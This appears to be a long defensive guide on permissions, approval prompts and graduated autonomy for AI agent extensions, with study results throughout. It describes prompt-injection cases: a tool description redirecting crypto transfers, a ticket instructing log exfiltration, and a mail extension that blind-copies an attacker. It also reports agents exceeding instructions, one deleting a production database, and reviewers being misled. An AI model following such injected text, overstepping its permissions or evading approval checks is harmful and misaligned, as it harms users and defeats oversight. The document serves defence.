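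The clearest test is postmark-mcp, an extension for sending mail. Such an extension has to receive the message and contact the mail service. The malicious version did the same but added one recipient. No limit on files or network addresses would have blocked it. A host that checked the recipients of each call might have, if the extra address appeared in the call.

Containment can replace review for an extension that has no private data to leak and can't do lasting harm, such as a unit converter in an empty sandbox. If an extension needs private data and an outbound connection at the same time, someone has to judge what it does with them.

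### Mixed grades in one session

Extensions with different grades often share a session, and the model reads all of their text together. Bühler and colleagues tested a server whose only advertised job was to tell the time. Its description contained an instruction for the agent to redirect any cryptocurrency transfer made with a separate wallet tool. AgentBound couldn't stop the attack because the wallet tool, not the time server, made the transfer, and it had permission to do so.

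Ordinary data can do the same. In an example from Errico and colleagues, a customer's support ticket contains instructions for the agent to collect logs from the company's data warehouse and upload them to an outside address.

The same problem affects every skill that consists only of instructions. The agent makes the calls through its other tools, so the host can't tell which calls the skill caused. A ceiling that applies only to the skill's own code would have no effect.

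The host should therefore lower the ceiling for the whole session:

1. The host marks each piece of text with its source. The mark is the grade of the extension that supplied it, or "outside" if someone outside the organisation may have written it.
2. Text from an unverified extension lowers every extension in the session to the "unverified" column. This starts when the host loads the extension's description, since the model reads the description before it calls any tool.
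3. Outside text lowers trusted extensions to the "verified" column, even if a trusted tool fetched it. Actions the operator had approved in advance then need approval again.
4. The lower ceiling stays in place until the host starts a new session without that text. A summary of the old session keeps the old mark.

Text from an extension restricted because of an unresolved finding should count as unverified. If the session already contains private data, the host should refuse to load an unverified extension that needs network access.

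The last step in the list matters because deselecting an extension doesn't remove its text. In ChatGPT, for example, selecting an app applies to a single message, but the app's results remain in the conversation.

Under this rule, one unverified currency converter would stop the finance team's agent from saving to the shared drive. The host can avoid that by running the converter in a separate session and passing back only a number. A wrong exchange rate can still cause a bad calculation, but a number can't contain instructions for the agent, as free text could.

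Microsoft plans to lower permissions during a task as well. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) reports that Dynamic Conditional Access can block an agent's writes while still letting it read, or require a person's approval for important actions. When the risk is higher, it can isolate or stop the agent. Microsoft's system reacts to signs of risk in the agent's behaviour and surroundings, so it could catch a verified extension that misbehaves, but it may miss an attack that looks normal. The session rule doesn't depend on detecting an attack, so a host would benefit from both. Nobody has yet measured how many attacks the session rule would stop, or how much useful work it would block.

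### Three examples

The table applies the overlap rule to a verified connector that searches notes, an unverified community skill that sorts invoices from a mailbox, and a trusted tool that a company's own engineers built to release software.

| Power | Notes-search connector (verified) | Community invoice skill (unverified) | In-house deployment tool (trusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading public data | None | None | Declared package sites |
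| Reading private data | Notes the user can open, except the personnel notebook | Invoices the user picks | The project's code and server settings |
| Reversible writes | None | Scratch folder | Test system |
| Irreversible actions | None | None | Production changes with approval; messages to one staff channel approved in advance |
| Outbound network access | The connector's own server | None | The company's servers and declared package sites |
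| Running code | None on the user's machine | Sandbox without a network connection | Sandbox with access to the project |
| Handling secrets | The host holds the login token | None | The host supplies a short-lived key |

The notes-search connector can only read notes. The company's policy excludes the personnel notebook, and the user's own rights exclude colleagues' private notes. But every search also sends the search terms to the connector's server, so a malicious web page could leak a bank account number the agent had just seen in an email by telling the agent to search the notes for it. The host should count any call to a remote tool as outbound access, even if the tool is marked "read-only". The risk is acceptable for this connector because its publisher already stores the notes and has passed an outside assessment of the server. An unverified connector with the same tools couldn't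 be used in a session with private data.

The community invoice skill requests the whole mailbox, the shared drive and an access key. Because it is unverified, it gets none of them. The clerk picks this month's invoices, the skill's script adds them up in the sandbox, and the clerk checks the result before moving it to the shared drive. Because the agent follows the skill's instructions, the team's verified mail connector is also limited to reading the messages the clerk picked. Otherwise, those instructions could make the agent search the mailbox through the connector. Picking the messages by hand takes a few minutes a month. If that becomes too much work, the team should request a review of the skill instead of loosening its limits.

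The deployment tool qualifies as trusted because a colleague other than its author reviewed the current version and the operator recorded the decision. It can update the test system without approval, since the team can restore that system from a copy. Production changes need approval even for a trusted tool. Bühler and colleagues cite a coding agent whose access to a live production database let it delete the database during a freeze on changes. Releasing software doesn't normally require deleting a database, so the tool shouldn't declare that power.

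The tool's own account may be the greater risk. Deployment tools often use a service account with full production rights, so an intern who can talk to the agent could release software through it. The host must check the intern's rights before it uses the account. If the agent also reads a customer's bug report during the session, the ceiling drops to the "verified" column, and even the message to the staff channel needs a person's approval.

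## Deciding when a person must approve an action

Wherever the permission matrix has "ask", the host waits for a person to consent. Each prompt takes time, and people who see too many stop reading them. The approval rule should therefore reserve prompts for the actions where a person's judgement matters most. It needs three inputs: the extension's grade, whether the action is irreversible, and whether the action is within the extension's declared capabilities.

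Metere offers a workable test for the second input. An action is reversible if the host holds a recent copy of whatever it changes and can restore that copy without outside help. A file change is therefore reversible if the host holds it in a buffer, but not if a script writes it straight to a drive the host can't restore. Sending private data to a new recipient is also irreversible because the data can't be called back, even if the tool is described only as a search tool.

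| Grade | Reversible and declared | Irreversible and declared | Not declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Run, within its tight limits | Block | Block |
| Verified | Run | Ask | Block |
| Restricted | Run if the restriction names it | Ask if the restriction names it | Block |
| Trusted | Run | Run if the operator approved this type in advance, otherwise ask | Block |

An unverified restricted extension stays within the top row. The last column specifies a block rather than an approval prompt because a busy user might overrule the review in a few seconds if prompted.

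### Metere's rule, level by level

Metere's policy uses the same three inputs but allows more calls. A component called the broker decides whether to allow each irreversible call. The broker can be a person, a written policy that the model can't access, or a remote service.

| Level | Irreversible and declared | Irreversible and undeclared | Extra check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | A person decides | A person decides | None |
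| Declared | Runs without a prompt | The broker decides and may ask a person | None |
| Tested | Runs without a prompt | The broker decides and may ask a person | The host compares its log with the actual changes and ends the session if they differ |
| Formal | Runs without a prompt | The broker decides and may ask a person | Same as "tested" |

Metere is inconsistent about undeclared calls. In another passage of the same paper, the host denies these calls regardless of what the skill requests, which is the safer reading.

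The policy requires the same approval prompts for "declared" and "tested" skills. Users are interrupted just as often when a publisher pays for testing, so publishers have little reason to provide more than a signature. The extra check also runs between rounds of work, so it may end a session after a harmful email has already been sent.

A signature should not be enough to let an extension take irreversible actions without a person's approval. Metere argues that asking about every irreversible call turns approval into rubber-stamping, and that a signer stakes a professional reputation on the examination. An expert who reads the files once may well judge better than a clerk with three seconds per prompt. But reading the files is no substitute for running the extension, and the operator bears the consequences if the signer is wrong. "Verified" already requires tests as well as reading, and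 even then the operator should choose which types of action may run unprompted.

### A day with 120 calls

Suppose the finance team's agent makes 120 extension calls in a day, and 30 of them are irreversible. Verified extensions make 24 of the 30, and 90% of those 24 are within the declared capabilities. If the host treats "verified" like Metere's "declared", it asks about the six calls from unverified extensions and the 10% of verified calls that are undeclared:

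Prompts = 6 + (24 × 0.1) = 8.4

| Rule | Prompts | Irreversible calls that run unprompted | Irreversible calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every call | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask about every irreversible call | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Metere's rule | About 8 | About 22 | 0 |
| The rule by grade, with nothing trusted | About 22 | 0 | About 8 |
| The rule by grade, with 14 calls of types the operator approved in advance | About 8 | 14 | About 8 |

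The approach in the last row reduces the team's prompts to the same number as Metere's rule, but it also blocks about eight calls, some of which the team may have wanted.

Suppose the reviewer missed a hidden instruction in a verified extension that emails payment reminders to customers. The instruction replaces the team's bank account number with an attacker's. The extension makes ten of the 24 verified calls, nine of them within its declaration. Under Metere's rule, nine customers a day, or 45 in a working week, receive the wrong account number, and nobody on the team is asked to approve the emails. The check for "tested" skills doesn't detect the problem, because each email went to an approved recipient and Metere's comparison doesn't cover their content. The team can still use the log to trace every affected customer afterwards.

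An operator who has approved reminders in advance runs the same risk, but chose it for one type of message, knowing what was at stake, instead of accepting it by default for everything the extension declares.

### Approval settings at Anthropic and OpenAI

None of the approval settings below depends on an extension's grade.

| Product | Options | What determines the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service for running hosted agents | always_allow, always_ask, auto | Where the tool came from, until the developer changes the setting |
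| Custom connectors in Claude Science | Ask each time, Always allow, Block | The same starting point for every tool, then the user's choice |
| Connectors in Claude Enterprise | Always allow, Needs approval, Blocked | The administrator's choice for write and delete tools |
| Apps in ChatGPT | Always ask, Allow read actions, Allow low-risk actions, Allow all actions | The type of action, its risk and the kind of account |

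Anthropic's *Permission policies* explains that in Managed Agents, built-in tools start at always_allow and MCP tools at always_ask, so a tool later added to an MCP server can't run without approval. A developer who switches the whole server to always_allow gives up that protection, so it is better to switch individual tools. Under "auto", Anthropic's server assesses each call in context. It runs safe calls, denies high-risk ones and pauses for a person when the assessment is inconclusive. The developer's software can't override a denial. But Anthropic's server treats everything in a user message as the user's intent, so an app that forwards text from strangers may get a risky call approved.

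In Claude Science, every tool on a custom connector is set to "Ask each time" by default. Anthropic's *Custom connectors* describes a "Skip approvals" switch for the whole connector, with a warning to use it only for developers the user trusts. The switch is close to a "trusted" grade, except that the user can turn it on without a review record. For Claude Enterprise, Anthropic suggests that whoever owns the data risk sign off separately on write access, which is a good practice to copy.

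ChatGPT's most permissive option, "Allow all actions", isn't in the standard account-wide or workspace-wide menus. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, it may be available for a single app or connected account. OpenAI also withholds the "Always allow" button from members of managed workspaces and for actions that need extra safety review. These limits protect users by preventing them from waiving some approvals, but a reviewed app and an unreviewed one can still have the same setting.

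Sometimes neither the host nor the server prompts a person for approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) describes two points where MCP allows a prompt. The host can prompt the person before it forwards a call, and the server can request a prompt through the host, but only if the host supports such requests. If it doesn't, the server must proceed or refuse without the person's answer, and the specification doesn't define which it should do. The host should be responsible for the prompt, since the operator controls it.

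### What people do with approval prompts

Users of Claude Code approve almost every request. Anthropic's published acceptance rate was 93% earlier in 2026 and 97% in August. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped paying attention.

A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks and, partway through each session, saw one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't protecting their own files, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for its automatic alternative. Still, the drop within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

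If the clerk had a 13.6% chance of noticing each bad payment reminder, the chance of catching at least one of the nine in a day would be 73%. With a 5% chance of noticing each one, it would be 37%. Both figures assume that noticing one bad email is independent of noticing the others, but someone who overlooks a changed account number once will probably overlook it again.

Experience seems to make people less careful about approving actions beforehand and more likely to step in during the work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so actual behavior may be worse. Two news reports on an earlier Anthropic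 study describe a similar shift. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting helps during a long coding task but can't reverse a payment the agent has already made.

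Tired users also turn the prompts off. In Anthropic's data, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had turned on automatic approval.

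*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and concludes, roughly, that fewer prompts always mean better decisions. An experiment with people complicates that conclusion. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

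| | Asked about every action | Set their own rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 66.8% |

The people who set rules saw fewer prompts and approved more of the actions they should have questioned. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they put off most decisions. Part of the gap in the last row may come from who saw the prompts, since people who chose "never" for a category saw none for it. Also, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Cutting prompts won't make people read the ones that remain, but it is worthwhile when they would otherwise see 50 or 100 a day.

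### Automatic approval

A host can have a second model judge each action instead of asking a person. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November. OpenAI offers a similar reviewer in Codex.

| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
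|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: 52 real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions | 17% | 0.4%, from a separate sample of 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Claude Code: the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Claude Code: attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research | 7% | Not reported |
| Claude Code: deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | 31.9% of those the classifier checked |
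| Codex: synthetic cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% | Not reported |
| Codex: synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | Not reported |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to overwriting a project's history.

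*Measuring the Permission Gate*, the independent test behind the 81%, used requests with a clear aim but an unclear scope, so its result doesn't represent ordinary use. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which Claude Code allows without running the classifier. When the expected command wasn't available, the agent often got the same effect by editing a file, so an approval rule has to cover the effect, whichever tool produces it. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the risky actions it did check.

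*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reduction in Codex's approval prompts with 10,000 actions. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, which needed no approval. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven, and only three cases reached a person. The sandbox therefore avoided far more prompts than the reviewer did. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it does not guarantee security.

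There are still reasons to involve a person, even though the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. The comparison covers shell commands, which are hard to read. Yan's participants saw actions described in plain language and blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones. The tasks were too different to compare the percentages directly, but people may do much better with emails and payments than with code. A clerk can also have information the model lacks, such as what a supplier said on the phone that morning.

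The automatic reviewer and the rule by grade should work in sequence. The reviewer may block any call or send it to a person, but it can't waive a prompt that the rule requires. Anthropic still advises reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems personally. But adding a person won't achieve much if the prompts stay as they are. In Anthropic's test, the testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check let through.

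### When a tool calls itself read-only

MCP servers can attach labels to their tools. One label marks a tool as read-only, meaning it changes nothing, and another marks its changes as possibly destructive. If a label is missing, the host should assume the riskier case. Hosts mainly use the labels to decide whether to ask a person for approval, but Model Context Protocol (2026) points out that a server can claim to be read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The specification therefore tells hosts not to trust labels from untrusted servers.

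A host that relied on these labels to skip approval would exempt many tools. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools on public servers in July 2026. At least 52.8% were declared read-only, or 26.0% without the largest publisher, and only 3.1% were declared destructive. The researchers didn't call any of the tools, so the census doesn't show how many of the labels are false.

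Having a model guess a tool's effects from its description doesn't solve the problem. Yan built such a classifier and simulated using it to enforce a ban on each category of action. It missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked, even though Yan hadn't included any descriptions written to deceive it.

OpenAI's directory also checks the labels. An automated review can flag a wrong value, and the developer may appeal. An action that sends an email can't be labeled "read-only", and a change isn't non-destructive just because a user could undo it. OpenAI states that the labels don't replace human confirmation of irreversible operations.

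The host can safely act on a label that makes it more careful. If Northgate marks a tool "destructive", the host should ask a person for approval, because Northgate gains nothing by falsely calling its tool destructive. The host should skip the approval prompt for a tool labeled "read-only" only after a reviewer has run that version, compared the account before and after, and recorded the result. If the tool later does something its description doesn't mention, the host should disable it, as *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends.

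### Actions that always need approval

Some actions can do so much damage that no operator should approve them in advance, even for a trusted extension:

- paying or transferring money
- publishing anything, or writing to someone outside the organisation for the first time
- deleting or overwriting data that the host can't restore
- changing passwords, access rights, security settings or logs
- changing a live system that other people depend on
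- installing or editing an extension, or changing its grade, permissions or approval rules

Most of these are also among OpenAI's examples of higher-risk actions or the actions that Claude Code's classifier blocks by default. The last one follows Metere, who requires approval whenever an agent tries to edit a loaded skill. Without that rule, an agent could rewrite a verified skill and the skill would keep its grade. The log records the skill's hash before and after the edit.

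These are minimum requirements, and an operator can block any of the actions outright. In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrator rights.

A team that makes 40 payments on the last day of each month would soon tire of 40 separate prompts. One approval can cover a fixed list of payees and amounts, as long as any change to the list needs a new approval. People may also read a list more critically than they read separate requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests, although some users who reject a plan probably just want a different one.

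### A prompt a person can judge

Many approval prompts show only the command, when the user needs to know its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command to clear old build files. In one project it deletes only files that the software can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history, because the project's settings define what "clean" means.

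The Caper system first runs each command in a sandbox copy with no network connection, then gives the approver a short report of what changed. If the approver refuses, the host restores the earlier copy. In a test where harmful behaviour was hidden inside ordinary tools, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks under Caper, compared with at least 35.3% under each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the matching harmless tasks. The approver in the test was a language model, so the result doesn't prove that people would improve as much, but people can't judge hidden effects either.

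A host can't try out an email in this way. It can show the final text, the attachments and the full recipient list:

| Part of the prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Send one email to Harlow Paper, at an address your team has never used (full address shown) |
| Content | The complete message, with the new bank account number highlighted, and the attachment "march.pdf" |
| Your request | "Ask Harlow about the missing invoice" |
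| Why you are being asked | New recipient outside the company |
| Can it be undone? | No |
| Extension | Supplier Mail 2.1, verified |
| Choices | Send once / Don't send / Don't contact this supplier during this task |

The prompt shows the user's request next to the action because the mismatch between them is the best clue here. Nobody asked the agent to mention bank details. The third choice follows Salerno and colleagues' suggestion to separate refusing one action from refusing the whole approach, because otherwise the agent may try the same thing another way. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the person may only be tired. The prompt therefore has no "always allow" button, and the operator grants advance approval elsewhere.

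The host should write the approval prompt from the values in the call and leave out the agent's explanation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns of attacks that show reviewers harmless-looking summaries or wear them down with many requests. Anthropic similarly hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. Even an accurate prompt shows only what the host sends, so it wouldn't show a blind copy that the server adds later, as postmark-mcp did.

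*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that operators occasionally plant a plainly wrong request to check whether people still read the prompts. The host must block the planted action even if the person approves it. If several people miss the error, the team needs fewer prompts or a different approver.

The host also needs a rule for approval requests that nobody answers. Anthropic's Managed Agents wait indefinitely, while Metere's interactive broker refuses the action after a time limit. Refusal is the better default for time-sensitive actions, because a payment that was correct on Friday may be a duplicate by Monday.

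## Deciding which extensions may run unattended

In an unattended run, nobody is present to approve the agent's actions. The finance team might have its agent sort invoices at 2 a.m., when a request for approval would go unanswered until morning. A mistake can also affect more files before anyone notices it. During the day, a clerk may notice after ten files that the agent is using the wrong folder, but overnight the agent could misfile the whole mailbox.

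An extension needs a grade to run unattended, because without one the host has no evidence that anyone identified the publisher or examined the installed version. But Invoice Sorter's review record covers only the extension itself, not whether the overnight task is suitable, how much the team could lose, whether the agent uses the extension properly or whether anyone could stop it.

| Grade | What the extension may do in an unattended run |
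|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing |
| Verified | Read and make reversible changes within its permissions; irreversible actions become drafts for a person |
| Restricted | The same within its narrower limits, if the restriction allows unattended work and no finding is unresolved |
| Trusted | The same as "verified", plus the types of irreversible action that the operator has approved in advance for unattended work |

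The rule for unverified extensions is stricter at night than during the day, when they may read private items the user picks. At night nobody is there to pick items, and text from one unverified extension would lower the permissions of every other extension in the session.

### A checklist for the operator

The operator should go through these conditions in order and stop at the first one that fails. The first few take minutes to check, while the fifth can take days of testing.

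1. Every extension in the session has the grade it needs, and the host confirms each one's hash when the run starts.
2. The operator has written down the task, including what the agent reads, where it writes and how to tell that it has finished.
3. The task includes no payment or other action that always needs approval, unless the agent can leave that action as a draft.
4. The operator could bear the worst possible loss.
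5. The agent has done the task on copies of real data, with the same model, host and extensions, often enough to support the failure rate the operator will accept.
6. The host ends the run at a fixed limit on time, spending and number of actions, and a named person can stop it from outside the agent.
7. Someone checks the results by a set time, and the team can restore whatever the run changed.
8. The permission has an end date, and it lapses sooner if an extension, the model or the task changes.

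For the fourth condition, the operator should assume that the agent does the most harmful thing its permissions allow and repeats it until someone notices:

Worst loss = loss per action × actions per run × runs before someone checks

Suppose the team lets the agent send up to 20 payment reminders a night to existing customers, and nobody checks the runs from Friday, Saturday and Sunday night until Monday. By then, 60 customers could have received the wrong bank account number. If the agent could send only five reminders a night, and ran only on nights before a working day, at most five customers could receive the wrong number before someone checked.

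The formula doesn't work for stolen data, because one leaked file of bank details could cause the entire loss, so limiting the number of actions gives little protection. The team has to keep the file out of the run or block every connection that could carry it outside.

### The agent's own reliability

Agents also do harm without a bad extension. In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday tasks, 8,340 of 53,100 runs (15.7%) failed at least one safety criterion. The runs covered 59 configurations of models and hosts. Some of the failed runs had produced no files, but the average failure rate without such runs was still 14.3% to 14.7%, depending on the host.

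About one in ten of the runs that met every correctness criterion still failed a safety criterion. A team that checks only whether the invoices add up would miss these failures. Under the fifth condition on the checklist, an unsafe action therefore has to count as a failure even when the result is right.

### Levels of autonomy and certificates

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that the user plays:

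| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Approves consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off |

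An unattended run is level 5, or level 4 if approvals can wait until morning. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same levels to classify the risk of agents that companies build themselves.

Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates". A developer would give a third party a working agent and evidence that it stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The third party would run its own private tests and issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would cover one set of tools and one environment, so adding an extension could invalidate it. Renewal could be quicker for minor changes.

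The evaluators would find an agent's level by first letting it work alone, then adding human help until it completes enough of the tasks. This measures how much help the agent needs but not how much damage it does while working, so a certificate for unattended work would need separate safety tests.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a different scale, which defines autonomy separately from permission. At A2 an agent may take a consequential action only after approval, at A3 it may act alone within set limits, and at A4 it may also delegate authority to other agents. Agents working overnight should normally have no more than A3 autonomy, because an agent that delegates could bring in extensions that the operator never checked.

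### Moving a skill up one level at a time

*The Agentic Company OS* has the most useful rule about who may change a level. Only a person can raise a skill from shadow to assist, then to autonomous-sampled and then to full, but a program with fixed rules may lower it after a severe regression. When a skill tries to act, ordinary code outside the model checks the skill's level against a protected copy of the record, so the agent can't promote itself by editing a file. Legal commitments, large refunds and hiring decisions need approval at every level.

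The design is less specific about the evidence for a promotion, and leaves open how results should otherwise change a skill's level. It also sets no sampling rate for "autonomous-sampled". If a person checks a random 10% of actions, the chance of catching at least one of k bad actions is 1 − 0.9^k. The agent would have to take seven bad actions before the person had a better than even chance of catching one.

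The proposal calls for companies to start with one department and rehearse returning the skill to "shadow" before expanding. But its main measure of success is how quickly a skill reaches full autonomy, which could tempt a team to promote it too soon. The proposal also measures the rates of regressions and rollbacks, and those should count for more.

### AWS's promotion and demotion thresholds

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, sets numerical thresholds. It describes a score from 0 to 100 based on an agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%.

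| Tier | Score range | Score needed for promotion into it | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | None, every agent starts here | Read and list |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Also write, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

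The system promotes an agent only if its score stays above the threshold for the whole window. The five-point margin stops an agent near a boundary from moving back and forth between tiers. The system demotes an agent as soon as its score falls below the tier's range, its safety mark falls below a separate floor, or the system detects an injection.

The safety floor is important because high marks elsewhere can make up for a low safety mark in the average. An agent with a safety mark of 81 and perfect marks elsewhere scores 96.2, enough for T4. AWS caps the safety mark according to how often people reject the agent's proposals, and a 19% rejection rate would cap it at 81. An agent whose operator rejects almost one proposal in five could therefore qualify for full access unless the floor prevents it, and AWS gives no value for the floor.

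Fifty actions is also a short record. The finance team's agent makes 120 extension calls a day, so it would reach fifty in less than half a day.

Several other parts of the design are worth copying. The system hides forbidden tools from the agent and checks every call outside the agent's process. It mixes in test cases with known answers to see whether the agent still behaves correctly. A change to the agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions triggers new tests, and one unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks the release. But a publisher who changes the code on a remote server without changing the tool definitions wouldn't trigger those tests.

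### What anyone has tested

In *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), a skill moves up when people correct a smaller share of its outputs than they did three review periods earlier, that share is below a set limit, and a person authorises the move. If a quality scorer is available, enough outputs must also pass it. Demotion is automatic.

Taken literally, the formula means that a skill that never needs correcting can never move up, because its correction rate is already zero and can't improve. A low correction rate may reflect an inattentive reviewer, so Weber and Taneja also advise planting errors to check whether the reviewer catches them.

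A simulation by Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tests the common advice to promote slowly and demote at once. The policy combines trust (T), stability (S) and risk (R) into a readiness score:

Readiness = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

The agent moves up one level after three consecutive scores at least 0.05 above its current band. It moves down only when the score drops by more than 0.10 in a single step. Shihab and colleagues ran this policy on 100 simulated histories and compared it with one that required three consecutive scores to move in either direction.

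| | Slow promotion, immediate demotion | Three consecutive scores either way |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before demotion after a sudden decline | 0 steps | 2 steps |
| Delay before promotion after recovery begins | 10.7 steps | 17.1 steps |
| Steps with too much authority in a gradual decline, out of 20 | 15.9 to 18.9 | About 10 |

The rule can miss a gradual decline. If readiness falls by 0.09 at a time from 0.70 to 0.25, the agent should drop from level 4 to level 1, but no single fall is large enough to trigger a demotion. AWS's design avoids this by demoting an agent whenever its score is below the tier's range, however slowly it fell. Any operator who copies the immediate demotion rule should include that condition.

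| Scheme | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| *The Agentic Company OS* | A position paper with no trial |
| AWS | A design with no published trial results |
| Feng and colleagues' certificates | A proposal |
| Weber and Taneja | A pilot that measured the quality of outputs, not the promotion rule |
| Shihab and colleagues | 100 simulated histories, with no real permissions attached to the levels |

None of this evidence shows that graduated autonomy reduces harm in a working company.

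### Should a good record earn more freedom?

Jiang and colleagues would let a skill act without approval for each step once it has behaved reliably over several supervised uses. It should lose that permission after a single safety violation.

The best argument for this is that supervised use provides evidence no store can collect. The finance team learns how Invoice Sorter handles their suppliers' odd formats with their model and settings. If a good record never reduced the number of prompts, people would keep approving harmless actions until they stopped reading the prompts. Constant checking can hamper AI agents too. In an experiment with teams of agents, *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) found that those that kept verifying everything hesitated longer and were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust.

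Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-as-API*, take the opposite view. Their protocol lets agents from different organisations call one another's skills, and each calling agent has one of four trust levels. Success never raises the level. It drops by one after three consecutive failures or when a joint project is completed, though completing a project never takes it below "known". The caller's record can support a new request for access, but it doesn't give the caller an ongoing right to access.

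This approach prevents a one-time collaboration from becoming permanent, forgotten access. It also gives an attacker less reason to build a good record first, as the developer of postmark-mcp did with 15 clean versions. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found that every AI seller in a simulated market where sellers depended only on their reputation planned to cheat near the end. These were stated plans in a game with a known ending, so they don't predict how publishers will behave, but they illustrate why a reputation is weak protection once its owner has nothing more to gain from it. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that financial penalties can change the incentives when reputation alone isn't enough.

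A good record can also make the overseer careless. In the experiment with agent teams, the more capable models cut their checking of a proven partner by roughly 60% to 85%.

Zhao and colleagues tested their rule in a case study with three agents reviewing a code change. The levels fell as programmed, which shows that the software works but not that it prevents harm. The rule is also lenient toward callers that alternate between failure and success, since they never reach three consecutive failures. The scheme assigns levels to the calling agent, so it would need adapting to grade a skill.

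When deciding whether an extension may run unattended, operators should treat a good record as evidence about accidental harm, but not about deliberate harm. A good record can justify fewer checks on the exact version that earned it, for tasks where the operator could bear the worst possible loss. The permission should expire, as Zhao and colleagues propose, so that a person has to decide again, and a single safety violation should end it immediately. A good extension will sometimes lose its permission through bad luck, but the operator then only has to give a few more approvals.

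### What a clean record can prove

If n independent test runs finish without a failure, and each run has the same chance of failing, the 95% upper bound on that chance is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures expected in 1,000 further runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60 |
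| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the team can't prove that from the record. Whether ten failures in 1,000 runs would be acceptable depends on how much harm each failure would do. The team could accept ten misfiled invoices but not ten leaked bank statements.

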